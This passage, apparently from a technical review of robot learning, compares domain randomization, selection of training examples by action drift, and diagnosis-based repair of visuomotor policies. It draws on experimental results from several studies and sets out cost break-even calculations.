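The researchers varied four families of nuisance: the appearance of the table and background, the lighting and shadows, distracting objects near the target, and the surface directly under the cubes (such as a patch of cloth). Each family had four levels, and six more conditions combined several families, for 22 conditions in all. Because the candidate examples came from these same conditions, the researchers also tested the policies on held-out nuisances, with colours, shadow angles and distractors they had not used in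 selection or training.

The table gives success rates from 0 to 1, averaged over three training runs. "Worst" is the lowest success rate in any single condition.

| Task | Examples added | Known nuisances, average | Known nuisances, worst | Held-out nuisances, average | Held-out nuisances, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | None | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| | 20 random | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
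| | 20 with the highest drift | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| | 20 selected by CFNBC | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| | 500 random | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Cube stacking | None | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| | 30 random | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| | 30 with the highest drift | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| | 30 selected by CFNBC | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| | 500 random | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

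Unlike RoboART's training experiment, this one includes random baselines with equal budgets, and CFNBC beat them in both tasks. More than half of its advantage came from the variety of the selected examples. In cube transfer under known nuisances, picking the examples with the highest drift instead of random ones added 0.18 to the success rate, and covering varied responses added another 0.22. In cube stacking, the two steps added 0.03 and 0.13.

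The results for cube stacking are weaker. On held-out nuisances, CFNBC averaged 0.48 and random selection averaged 0.42. This difference is small for three training runs, and D'urso and colleagues do not claim statistical significance for any of their results. All three policies trained on 30 examples also failed almost every time in at least one held-out condition.

In both tasks, 500 random examples beat the selected ones under both known and held-out nuisances. The gap was largest for held-out nuisances in cube transfer, where the random examples scored 0.90 and the selected ones 0.57. This is likely because a large random set includes more colours, shadows and distractors, some of which resemble the held-out ones. The selected examples can only come from the candidate pool, and a set of 20 leaves out most of it.

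The benefit of selection therefore depends on how much human work each additional example requires. In these experiments the simulator had already generated the candidates, so training on several hundred of them would have required no further human work. Selection would save more work if a person had to set up each chosen condition in a real room and demonstrate the task there. D'urso and colleagues suggest using action drift to decide which scenes to set up, but they have not tested CFNBC on a real robot.

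### What happens when someone repairs only one nuisance

When a robot fails among distracting objects, a natural response is to collect more demonstrations with distracting objects. D'urso and colleagues tested this approach in cube stacking by fine-tuning a separate policy for each family of nuisance, using 30 random examples from that family alone. Each policy improved on its own family and sometimes on others, but still failed every trial in at least one of the 22 conditions.

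A single unrepaired condition is enough to make the worst-case score zero. The original policy never succeeded among distracting objects at any of the four levels, so examples of new lighting could raise the worst case only if they also taught the policy to ignore objects. Repairing only the distractor failures still left the six combined conditions, all of which also changed the surface under the cubes.

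Covering all the families helped even without selecting examples by drift. With the same budget of 30, random examples from the whole pool raised the worst case to 0.10, random examples balanced across the families raised it to 0.13, and CFNBC raised it to 0.20. So about half of CFNBC's worst-case improvement over single-family repair came from including every family, which doesn't require measuring the policy.

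But choosing the right families was not enough for a good average. The balanced random set averaged 0.63 over all 22 conditions, only slightly above the purely random set's 0.60, while CFNBC averaged 0.76. Examples within a family differ in how much the policy learns from them, and the useful ones can't be identified from a label such as "lighting".

Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) also found in *RoboMD* that narrow repairs had limited effects. Their system uses labelled successes and failures to learn which variations of a scene are likely to make a policy fail, then ranks those variations for further training. The table shows the results for a policy that lifts an object in simulation.

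| Fine-tuning data | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 67.9% |
| One type of failure | 71.3% |
| Two types | 75.8% |
| Three types | 75.4% |
| Four types | 80.0% |
| All known failures | 85.5% |
| Failures selected by RoboMD | 92.8% |

In this task, 1.3 GB of carefully selected data beat 9.0 GB of data on all known failures. This differs from D'urso and colleagues' finding that 500 random examples beat 20 or 30 selected ones. Sagar and colleagues tested fine-tuning on only one task. They also do not give the amount of data for the rows with one to four types, so some of the gradual rise may come from more data rather than more types.

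These results suggest that an owner who flags a single feature in DFA should expect a repair limited to that feature. If the owner flags table colour, the robot may learn to work on tables of any colour but still fail when a cereal box stands next to the mug. The experiment with single families doesn't test DFA directly, though. DFA's copies include every value of the flagged feature, so they cover it more thoroughly than 30 random examples would.

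A local repair may be enough for a particular home. Suppose that, after the flag, the robot succeeds in 90% of cases when only the table's colour has changed and never when anything else has. Suppose also that a broader repair succeeds in 76% of cases of either kind, a figure borrowed from CFNBC's average for cube stacking. The broader repair would be better overall unless colour changes made up more than 84% of the changes in that home (0.76 ÷ 0.90). The flag would therefore be the better choice for an owner whose only problem is a new tablecloth, but not for one with a cluttered kitchen.

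Even when drift is measured, a person must still judge which factors are nuisances. If the instruction is to put a block in the blue bowl, painting that bowl red should change the robot's action, so a good policy will show a large drift. If bowl colour were on the list of nuisances, CFNBC would train the policy to stop responding correctly to this change. D'urso and colleagues prevented such errors by making sure themselves that every change on their list preserved the task.

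Flags and drift could therefore be combined. The owner could first remove any feature that matters from the list, and drift could then be used to select examples from the remaining features, including ones that have not yet caused a failure in that home. With DFA alone, the owner has to see the robot fail and demonstrate the task again for each new weakness.

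## What factor-by-factor experiments show about varying everything

Action drift measures how a trained policy reacts to a change, but not how much the policy would gain from training with that change. To measure the gain, researchers train policies that differ only in which factors were varied in their training data, then run the same tests on all of them. Jin and colleagues point out that designers usually randomize many factors at once, which hides what each one contributes.

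### Five factors on a real robot

Jin and colleagues separated five factors in a study with more than 10,000 real trials. They used behaviour cloning to train OpenVLA-OFT, a refined version of the OpenVLA robot model, entirely in simulation, with 100 demonstrations for each combination of task and choice of factors. The five tasks were pressing a bell, putting a cup on a coaster, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking two bowls and picking up two bottles.

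The simulator could change the textures of the walls and table, change the lights, add distracting objects, move the head camera by up to 1 cm, and raise or lower the table by up to 3 cm. In this experiment, every value stayed fixed within a demonstration. The policies then controlled a real two-armed robot in a plain scene and in scenes with new table coverings, coloured lighting, distractors or replacement objects. Each row of the table gives success rates averaged over the five tasks, with at least 260 real trials per task.

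| What training varied | Simulated tests | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.4% | 7.2% |
| Distractors | 21.8% | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Background | 27.4% | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 32.6% | 20.8% |
| Table height | 38.6% | 26.6% |
| Height, camera and distractors | 39.6% | 28.4% |
| Height, camera and lighting | 44.8% | 30.8% |
| Height, camera and background | 46.2% | 34.2% |
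| All five | 52.8% | 37.8% |

Varying everything worked best in every task, but most of the gain came from a few factors. Table height, camera position and background together accounted for 27 of the 31 percentage points gained, with more than 19 from table height alone. Distractors alone added about one point, which could be chance. The ten training sets ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real robot, so the researchers could have identified the most useful factors without hardware.

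The gains from varying each factor overlap. Measured separately, they add up to 48 points, but varying all five factors together added only 31. Varying camera position alone added almost 14 points, yet varying height, camera position and distractors together added less than two points more than varying height alone.

In the combined rows, the detailed trial counts for the three-factor training sets are identical for the bell and bottle tasks, and the bell counts disagree with the reported bell success rates. This looks like a copying error. Without the bell task, the best three factors still supply 85% of the gain.

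### Why table height mattered so much

The researchers did not deliberately change the table height or camera position in the real tests, so varying them in training did not simply let the policies practise the test conditions. Pooling the trial counts for all five tasks shows where each factor helped:

| What training varied | Plain scene | New background | New lighting | Distractors | Replacement objects |
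|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 6% | 8% | 4% | 8% |
| Distractors | 13% | 6% | 9% | 9% | 7% |
| Lighting | 22% | 11% | 17% | 6% | 11% |
| Background | 23% | 17% | 17% | 8% | 14% |
| Camera position | 34% | 17% | 26% | 13% | 22% |
| Table height | 42% | 24% | 32% | 15% | 29% |
| All five | 51% | 38% | 45% | 25% | 41% |

Varying the table height during training helped policies handle new backgrounds, new lighting and distractors more than training with variation in each of those factors did. This is probably because the policies trained without randomization failed in 88% of trials even in the plain scene. A policy gains little from learning to ignore clutter if it can't yet put a cup on a coaster on an empty table.

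Distractors lowered success rates more than any other test condition, even though varying them in training brought only a small gain. They halved the success rate even of policies trained on all five factors. An earlier paper, *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Alghonaim and Johns, 2020), found that varying both distractors and textures was important when a network had to estimate an object's position and orientation in unfamiliar, cluttered photographs. That network did not have to control a robot, so failures of movement could not hide the benefit.

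Jin and colleagues suggest that varying the geometry strengthens the link between what the policy sees and how it moves. When the table height varies, for example, the policy has to judge the height from the image because it can no longer memorize how far to lower the gripper.

A simpler explanation is that the real table and camera were never exactly where the simulator had them, and an error of a centimetre can make a grasp fail. *SimWeaver* (2026), a system that trains robots to handle cloth, varied table height for this reason. For grasping silk, it varied the height only from 1.5 cm below nominal up to nominal, because only calibration errors in that direction spoil the grasp. Jin and colleagues' experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

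### What copied actions cannot supply

The correct motion depends on the table's height, so reusing old actions with edited images could not have produced the gain from varying that height. *DexJoCo* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for robot hands, replays recorded motions under new lighting, table textures and camera positions, but varies table height to obtain new motions.

Moving the camera, by contrast, does not change the correct joint movements. Reusing the recorded actions could therefore have produced the gain from varying the camera as well as the gain from varying the background, provided that a simulator or an image model could render the scene from the new camera position.

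Object position also changes the correct motion, and it had the largest effect in *AffordSim*'s banana test. Leaving position variation out of training reduced successes across four policies from 12 to 2 out of 40 real trials, while leaving out lighting variation reduced them only to 11.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested copied actions on a larger scale in *LIBERO-Plus*. They replayed recorded actions in simulated scenes with changed conditions and kept the successful runs. They then trained OpenVLA-OFT further on the resulting demonstrations, which numbered more than 20,000. The table compares the model's success rates before and after this training on a benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks.

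| Change in the test | Before | After | Varied in the new training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6% | 92.8% | Yes |
| Sensor noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | Yes |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | Only by adding objects |
| Arm's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% | No |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% | Yes |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% | Yes |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% | Yes |

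The largest gain was in handling changes in camera viewpoint, where the old actions remain correct. The arm's starting pose, which the new data had not varied, remained the worst weakness. Fei and colleagues also left out demonstrations with the target object in a new place, because automatically generated motions for them were unreliable. Broad randomization that only re-renders old demonstrations therefore omits some of the variation a robot needs most.

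The camera result probably overstates how well the policy would handle very different viewpoints, since the training viewpoints were only 5° from the test viewpoints. Some of the improvement may also come from the additional training, since there was no comparison with a policy trained on an equal amount of extra data without the variations.

### Redrawing the scene at every frame

How often the simulator randomizes a factor also matters. Jin and colleagues compared randomizing the background, lighting and camera position once per demonstration with randomizing them at every frame.

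| Factor | Redrawn once per demonstration | Redrawn every frame |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 20.8% | 26.7% |
| Background | 15.4% | 21.0% |
| Lighting | 12.9% | 13.7% |

Averaged over the five real-robot tasks, policies trained with the camera position randomized every frame did as well as those trained with varied table heights. Randomizing backgrounds produced the largest single improvement, raising success on the cup task from 10.2% to 23.1%.

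Jin and colleagues attribute the benefit to continuous change, which stops a policy from relying on a fixed scene. But redrawing every frame also produces far more variety. With one draw per demonstration, 100 demonstrations contain at most 100 backgrounds. The cup task takes about 174 steps, so redrawing at every step gives about 17,400 draws from a library of 11,000 textures. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that uses the same number of backgrounds under both schedules.

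### Rendering and practice can matter as much as variation

Even with all five factors varied, poor graphics hurt the policies. By Jin and colleagues' trial counts, average success on the real robot was 15% with low-quality rendering, 30% with medium quality and 38% with high quality. The gain from medium to high quality, which they call marginal, was about twice the gain from varying lighting and distractors in addition to the best three factors during training.

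Alghonaim and Johns found a similar effect when estimating an object's position. As they improved the rendering across eight quality levels, the average sideways error on real photographs fell from 4.4 cm to 0.5 cm. The first step, which added only directional lights, removed about two thirds of the error.

Realistic physics mattered less in Jin and colleagues' tasks. When they trained the policies with almost no gravity or friction, average success was still 30%. Physical variation may still be important for a task such as Dactyl's, where the hand has to keep a cube from slipping.

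Reinforcement learning in simulation also helped, even when the scenes did not vary. A version of the model that succeeded in 5.6% of real trials reached 33.4% after reinforcement learning in unvaried scenes and 42.8% after the same training in randomized ones. For these tasks, reinforcement learning therefore added more than randomizing the scenes did.

### A walking robot that mainly needed varied lighting

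Spatial factors do not dominate in every task. In *VLK*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to walk to named objects and carry boxes, using images rendered from scans of real rooms. They then tested its walking in simulation, with changes to the lighting and the camera.

| What training varied | Success in walking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Camera | 48% |
| Lighting | 87% |
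| Lighting and camera | 90% |

Lighting alone accounted for 46 of the 49 percentage points. One reason may be that walking tolerates larger spatial errors than grasping. The robot succeeded if it stopped within 0.5 m of the target without hitting it. Training varied the camera's angle by up to 3°, which shifts the apparent position of an object 3 m away by about 16 cm. A walking robot can still stop in the right area with a 16 cm error that would make a gripper miss the cup.

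The size of each change also matters. The simulated light could come from any direction and varied almost fourfold in brightness, while the camera moved by no more than 2 cm. Smaller lighting changes and larger camera shifts could have reversed the order. Wang and colleagues take the result as evidence that visual variation is important for transfer to the real robot, but this comparison covered only simulated walking.

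### Variation that helps with one factor and hurts with another

Training a policy to handle variation in one factor can make it worse at handling others. Hanwen Wang (2025) tested this in *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies* using six simulated tasks, mostly assembly and moving objects. Each training set added variation in one of four factors, and Wang tested the resulting policies on changes in all four. The ordinary policies succeeded in 77% of trials on average when none of the factors changed.

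| What training varied | New camera positions | New lighting | New table textures | New table heights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 25% | 56% | 12% | 50% |
| Camera position | 77% | 28% | 8% | 17% |
| Lighting | 24% | 76% | 16% | 53% |
| Table texture | 28% | 45% | 75% | 39% |
| Table height | 16% | 63% | 18% | 73% |

These results give little support to Hanwen Wang's conclusion that the factors reinforce each other. Varying a factor greatly improved success in tests of that factor but raised it by at most seven points in tests of the others. Varying the camera halved success under new lighting and cut it by two thirds at new table heights. The policy may have had too much to learn from 100 widely spaced camera positions, or those positions may not have included the ordinary view used in the other tests.

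Varying table height helped much less with the other factors in Hanwen Wang's experiments than it did in Jin and colleagues'. This fits the explanation based on calibration errors, because Wang's policies trained and ran in the same simulator, so there was no mismatch with a real table for the variation to compensate for.

In a separate test, a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation had to grasp a cube with a real arm. Varying the camera, lighting, object colour and table height together raised success from 28% to 44%. This supports combining the factors, but it does not show how much each contributed.

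#### The cost of varying the camera depends on the network

*An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* (Nakura, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing the network can remove most of the downside of varying the camera. The policies use a transformer, which divides each image into patches and needs each patch's position as an input. That position is usually the patch's row and column in the image. When the camera moves, a cabinet handle appears in a different row and column, even though it has not moved relative to the robot.

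Nakura and colleagues instead used depth measurements and the known camera position to calculate each patch's position relative to the robot's base, so the handle has the same coordinates from every viewpoint. They compared the two methods in a simulated cabinet-opening task, measuring how far the robot opened the door as a percentage of how far an expert program opened it.

| Position given to the network | Fixed cameras | Randomized cameras |
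|---|---|---|
| Row and column in the image | 59.1% | 39.5% |
| Location relative to the robot | 69.1% | 64.4% |

Randomizing the cameras lowered the score by almost 20 points when the policy used image positions, but by less than five when it used positions relative to the robot. The training data and the part of the network that produces the actions were the same in both cases, so the loss from broad variation depends on more than the factor itself. Viewpoints outside the training range were still harder, and the better policy scored 51.4% on them.

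The remedy needs calibrated cameras and a depth measurement for every image. Some designers instead keep the camera close to one position. For example, *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* describes aligning the simulated camera with the real one, then varying its position and focal length only slightly.

### Several changes at once

Jin and colleagues changed one condition at a time in their real-world tests. A new kitchen changes many conditions at once, so how useful these tests are depends on whether the effects combine predictably.

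*Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) first ranked individual factors by how much each reduced the success of a real robot that had learned from more than 115,000 demonstrations. The robot picked up the requested object in 91.7% of trials in familiar conditions, 88.9% with new backgrounds, 83.3% under new lighting, 80.6% with new distractors, 52.8% with new table textures and 45.8% with a new camera direction.

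Xie and colleagues then changed two factors together. A new table texture with new distractors gave 50.0%, close to the 52.8% for the texture alone. In simulation, 16 of the 21 possible pairs gave results within 6% of the harder factor alone. They conclude that researchers can mostly study factors one at a time.

Fei and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They tested pairs of six kinds of change on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials per condition. Let $s_0$ be the success rate with no change, $s_A$ and $s_B$ the rates with one change each, and $s_{AB}$ the rate with both. Their measure of interaction has the same sign as

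$$s_0\,s_{AB} - s_A\,s_B$$

This measure is zero if each change multiplies the success rate by the same fraction whether or not the other is present. Suppose success is 90% normally, 60% with a new camera position and 45% with sensor noise. The camera change then multiplies success by two thirds and the noise by one half, which predicts 30% with both. If these changes behaved like Xie and colleagues' typical pair, success with both would be about 45%, the same as with the harder change alone. Fei and colleagues consistently found negative values, which in this example would mean success below 30% with both changes.

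Different measures therefore cannot explain the disagreement, but different training data might. Xie and colleagues trained their simulated policies in scenes where all the factors varied, while OpenVLA-OFT had learned the standard benchmark tasks without deliberate variation. If that is the reason, varying several factors together during training may be useful partly because it prepares a policy for combinations. Neither study tested this by training the same policy both ways.

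### People still decide what "everything" includes

In these experiments, varying everything means varying each factor on a short list. Jin and colleagues' list has five factors and omits object mass and friction. They used the simulator *RoboTwin 2.0* (2025), whose designers had already chosen to support variation in clutter, textures, lighting, table height and instructions. To avoid confusing the policy, the simulator excludes distractors that are similar to the target in appearance or meaning.

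Designers also choose which factors to vary based on the task. *SimWeaver* varies lighting, table texture and table height only for grasping silk, the task it uses to study visual changes. For the other four tasks, it mainly varies the cloth's starting position and arrangement. An experiment designed this way can show which of the chosen factors helped, but not whether an omitted factor would have been useful.

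The ranking also depends on the policy's training data. New backgrounds were the easiest change for Xie and colleagues' real robot, but in simulation they were harder than new distractors or lighting. The researchers suggest this is because the real demonstrations already contained many backgrounds. Someone who relied on the real-robot ranking and didn't vary backgrounds in a new dataset could end up with a policy that handles new backgrounds poorly.

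Finally, a small drop in success can mean that a policy ignores something it should use. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell relatively little when Fei and colleagues reworded its instructions, and on one group of tasks it did about as well with no instruction. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually still went for the original object.

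## Data, compute and human time

Broad randomization mainly takes computing and engineering time, which designers spend before the robot reaches its user. DFA, which varies only diagnosed factors, mainly takes the user's time after each failure. Published computing budgets can overstate how much computing randomization needs, because they include the computing used to learn the task itself.

### Dactyl's computing budget

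To train Dactyl's Rubik's cube policy, Akkaya and colleagues used 64 V100 GPUs and 920 machines with 32 CPU cores each. The CPUs ran the simulated hands, and the GPUs updated the network. Training took several months and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. Some of that was development work, since the researchers kept changing the simulator, the ADR algorithm and the network. Restarting after each change to the network would have taken weeks or months, so they trained the new network to imitate the old one and continued training from there.

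Turning a Rubik's cube with one robot hand would be hard to learn even in a single, unvaried simulation. Akkaya and colleagues do not separate the resources needed for the task itself from those added by randomization.

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (OpenAI, 2018) reports that a policy for manipulating a block needed about 3 years of simulated experience without randomization and about 100 years to perform equally well in a fully randomized simulation. Training time rose from 1.5 hours to 50. Both runs simulated about two years per hour, so training took longer because the policy needed more experience.

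Most of the training time went on learning to cope with varied physics, which OpenAI could not skip without hurting performance on the real hand. Without physics randomization, the median number of successful rotations in a row on the real hand fell from 13 to 2, and without any randomization it was 0. The 33-fold increase in training time is specific to that task and those randomization ranges, so dividing Dactyl's 13,000 years of simulated experience by 33 would not give the training time for a cube policy without randomization.

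### GPU simulation since 2019

Newer simulators can run thousands of robots on a single GPU, which removes the need for a large CPU cluster. In *DeXtreme* (2022), a four-fingered hand learned the block task with ADR in 2.5 days on eight A40 GPUs. Its averages in three sets of ten real trials, run on different days, ranged from 20.8 to 27.8 successes in a row. OpenAI's matched ADR run averaged 13.3 after almost 14 days of training, and its longest run averaged 32.0 after months. These scores are only roughly comparable because the hands and block-tracking methods differed and OpenAI stopped each trial at 50 successes.

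A policy with hand-set ranges trained in 34 hours instead of 60 on the same eight GPUs, using about 42 years of simulated experience. It averaged between 10.0 and 14.8 successes.

Faster simulation did not reduce the work on the real hand. After 10 to 15 trials, the team had to replace cables, tighten screws and rest the hand for a few hours. Policies trained with the same randomization ranges but different random seeds performed quite differently on the hardware, so a team may have to train and test several.

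Recent computing budgets vary widely with the task. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) trained humanoid robots to walk while varying friction, mass, terrain and action delay, and pushing the robots at intervals. *Learning Robust Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation from Joint Sensors with Proprioceptive Transformer* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a hand to spin a cube around one axis without a camera. In *VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025), a humanoid used its camera to walk between two tables, put down one object and pick up another.

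| System | Hardware for training | Reported training time |
|---|---|---|
| Rubik's cube, Akkaya and colleagues | 64 V100 GPUs and 920 CPU machines | Several months |
| Block, *DeXtreme* | 8 A40 GPUs | 2.5 days |
| Walking, Seo and colleagues | 1 RTX 4090 GPU | 15 minutes |
| Spinning a cube, Yao and colleagues | 1 RTX 4070 Ti SUPER GPU | – |
| Carrying objects, Xue and colleagues | 16 L40S GPUs, then 64 | – |

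Short training runs matter because designers usually have to correct the simulator and retrain several times. Seo and colleagues report that randomization still lowers sample efficiency and had pushed humanoid training times back up to several hours. They made training fast again mainly by using algorithms that reuse old data.

Training on varied images still takes a lot of computation. Xue and colleagues estimate that simulation runs at least ten times slower with rendering than with physics alone. They therefore used 16 GPUs to train a "teacher" policy on the simulator's exact measurements, then 64 GPUs to train a "student" to imitate it from randomized images. With only one or two GPUs, the teacher never reached a high success rate. Because the teacher received no images, its need for computing power came from the task, not from visual randomization.

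Some teams still have to train at a smaller scale. *ISyHand* (2025) used DeXtreme's method to train a new robot hand, but because of the computing cost, it used a sixteenth as many simulated hands and trained only one policy. Even after randomized training, a robot may need practice on the real task. In *SERNF* (2026), a hand that had learned to rotate a cube in randomized simulation practiced on the hardware for seven further 15-minute rounds.

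Engineering time can be a greater burden than computing. The VIRAL robot succeeded in 54 of 59 real trials, yet Xue and colleagues judge that a few days of good remote-controlled demonstrations can often beat months of simulation engineering for a specific task. A narrow task can require little data. In *FINGR*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026) recorded 36 remote-controlled sequences, about 43 minutes in all, and the resulting robot hand system solved all ten 2×2×2 Rubik's cubes they tried. The task was much easier than Dactyl's because the cube carried tracking markers, the policy turned only two of its layers, and the robot could put the cube on a table to change its grip. The experiment also didn't test robustness to new conditions.

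*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) still describes simulation as the main way to learn in-hand reorientation, because the movements are hard for people to demonstrate. It also cites DrEureka, in which a language model chooses randomization ranges that perform as well as human-designed ones on dexterous tasks. This could reduce the engineering time needed for randomization.

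### Counting the possible scenes

Varying everything can seem hopeless because the number of combinations multiplies with each added object. In VIMA, where Peng and colleagues tested DFA, an object can have any of 29 shapes and 81 colours, which gives 2,349 combinations. Two objects have about 5.5 million, and four have about 30 trillion. If the user flags the colour of one object, DFA needs at most 81 versions of the demonstration, however many other objects are on the table.

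This count overstates the cost of broad randomization, because random sampling does not have to visit every combination. Each random scene shows one colour and one shape for every object at once. The chance that a particular colour of one object is still missing after $N$ scenes is

$$\left(\frac{80}{81}\right)^N$$

After 81 random scenes, there is still a 37% chance that a given colour hasn't appeared, so random sampling is less efficient than making one copy per colour. But 1,000 random scenes have a better than 99.9% chance of including every colour and shape of both objects, although they cover less than 0.02% of the 5.5 million combinations. That may be enough if the policy can learn to ignore colour and shape separately. In D'urso and colleagues' experiments, 500 random examples were often enough.

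Random sampling works less well when a failure depends on a particular combination. Suppose the robot fails only when a green block sits beside a green bowl. That pair appears in one out of 6,561 random scenes on average, so 1,000 scenes have a 14% chance of including it.

The number of combinations can also make DFA's exhaustive search slow. With two objects, there are only 216 ways to change a single colour or shape. If no single change restores the right behaviour, there are 16,144 ways to change two features, and the search may have to run the policy in each edited scene. In the worst case, it must try all 5.5 million combinations. Flagging keeps the training set small, but finding the feature to flag takes little compute only when a small edit explains the failure.

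### What one diagnosis costs

The costs of a successful diagnosis fall partly on the user and partly on the computer:

| Step | Main cost | What makes it more expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate the task once | User's time | A long or difficult task |
| Search for an edit that restores success | Runs of the policy | More objects, more concepts, or a cause that involves several features |
| Compare two runs and answer a question | User's time | Long runs or subtle differences |
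| Edit the demonstration | Image editing | More values of the flagged feature and more frames |
| Fine-tune the policy | GPU time | More copies and a larger network |

Editing demonstrations from a real robot can take substantial work because it has to be done for every frame. For example, a 30-second demonstration at 10 images per second has 300 frames, so making 80 copies in new colours would require 24,000 edited images per camera. A simulator can render these easily, but a generative image model takes longer, and somebody may have to check the results.

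If the user flags both the colour and shape of an object, one demonstration yields up to 2,349 versions. The user's time hardly increases, but editing and fine-tuning may take much longer.

### When randomization becomes cheaper

A simple calculation can compare a cost that designers pay once with a cost that recurs. Let $r$ be the extra cost of randomizing training, beyond the cost of learning the task. Let $e$ be the one-time cost of building DFA's list of concepts and its image editor, and $c$ the cost of diagnosing and repairing one failure. If randomization would have prevented all $n$ failures, the two strategies cost the same when

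$$r = e + nc, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{r-e}{c}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that randomization costs $20,000, the editor costs $5,000 and each diagnosis costs $15 in computing and the user's time. The break-even point is 1,000 failures. At two failures per home, diagnosis is cheaper only for a manufacturer with fewer than 500 customers. If randomization costs less than the editor ($r < e$), perhaps because the designers already have a suitable simulator, randomization is cheaper for any number of failures.

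Randomization rarely prevents every failure, though. If it prevents only a share $s$ of them, and the designers use DFA to repair the rest, they must pay for the editor in either case. The break-even point becomes

$$n = \frac{r}{sc}$$

With the same illustrative costs and $s = 0.8$, this is about 1,667 failures, or 833 homes. The value of $s$ falls when users disagree, for example about whether the glass object counts as a mug.

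The cost per failure should include the damage. If each failure also breaks a $20 mug, $c$ rises from $15 to $35, and the break-even point in the first calculation falls from 1,000 failures to 429. But a manufacturer might send one owner's repair to everyone with the same preference. Then $n$ is the number of distinct failures instead of the number of occurrences, and diagnosis could remain cheaper even with thousands of customers.

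Cheaper GPUs reduce only the computing portion of $r$. If computing makes up $2,000 of the $20,000, a tenfold price cut lowers the first break-even point from 1,000 failures to 880. Halving the $18,000 of engineering instead lowers it to 400. Randomization is not always a one-time expense, since a new task or hardware change may require retraining.

### Teaching named invariances with still images

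Designers can also make policies robust with less effort by using data that needs neither a robot's actions nor simulated physics. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2025) trained policies to cope with three named factors: camera viewpoint, lighting and distracting objects. The training combined ordinary demonstrations with still images of the same scene under different conditions. The images do not need action labels because these changes don't affect what the robot should do.

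The method trains the policy's image encoder to give similar features to images of the same state and different features to images of different states. If $d$ is the squared distance between the features of two images, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} d & \text{same state} \\ \max(0,\; 0.5 - d) & \text{different states} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the features of two images are a distance $d = 0.2$ apart. If the images show the same pen and cup under different lights, the penalty is 0.2, and training brings the features closer together. If the pen has moved, the penalty is 0.3, and training pushes the features apart until $d$ reaches 0.5. If training used only the first kind of pair, the encoder could avoid all penalties by giving every image the same features. The encoder also learns to predict how the camera has moved and where the important objects are. These extra tasks raised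 success by about 29 percentage points.

For each real task, such as putting a pen in a cup or opening a tap, Yang and colleagues collected 200 remote-controlled demonstrations. They also recorded 50 still scenes with about 200 images each, moving the robot's arm by hand between poses. They generated more images with simulators and a game engine, which needed realistic graphics but not realistic physics.

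Across changes in viewpoint, lighting and clutter, the method tested by Yang and colleagues succeeded about 40 percentage points more often than behaviour cloning and 18 points more often than training on demonstrations altered by generative models. They ran 20 real-world trials of each method. The generative models could rotate the viewpoint by at most about 30°. The results show that still images can make a given set of demonstrations more useful, but Yang and colleagues did not measure how many extra demonstrations would have had the same effect.

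Existing recordings can supply some of the images. Yang and colleagues used about 2,000 recordings from DROID, a public robot dataset. Adding them to ordinary behaviour cloning left success from new viewpoints at roughly 20% to 30%. The new method used the same recordings and raised success to 60% on one task and 70% on another, with no further robot data.

Still images are easy to collect, but handling new viewpoints took many of them. With ten variations of each scene, increasing the number of scenes from 100 to 10,000 raised success from 27% to 43%, a gain of 16 points for a hundred times as many images. With 10,000 scenes, increasing the variations from 5 to 20 raised success from 38% to 48%, a gain of 10 points for four times as many images. Designers who already have many scenes may gain more for their effort by photographing each from more angles than by adding new ones.
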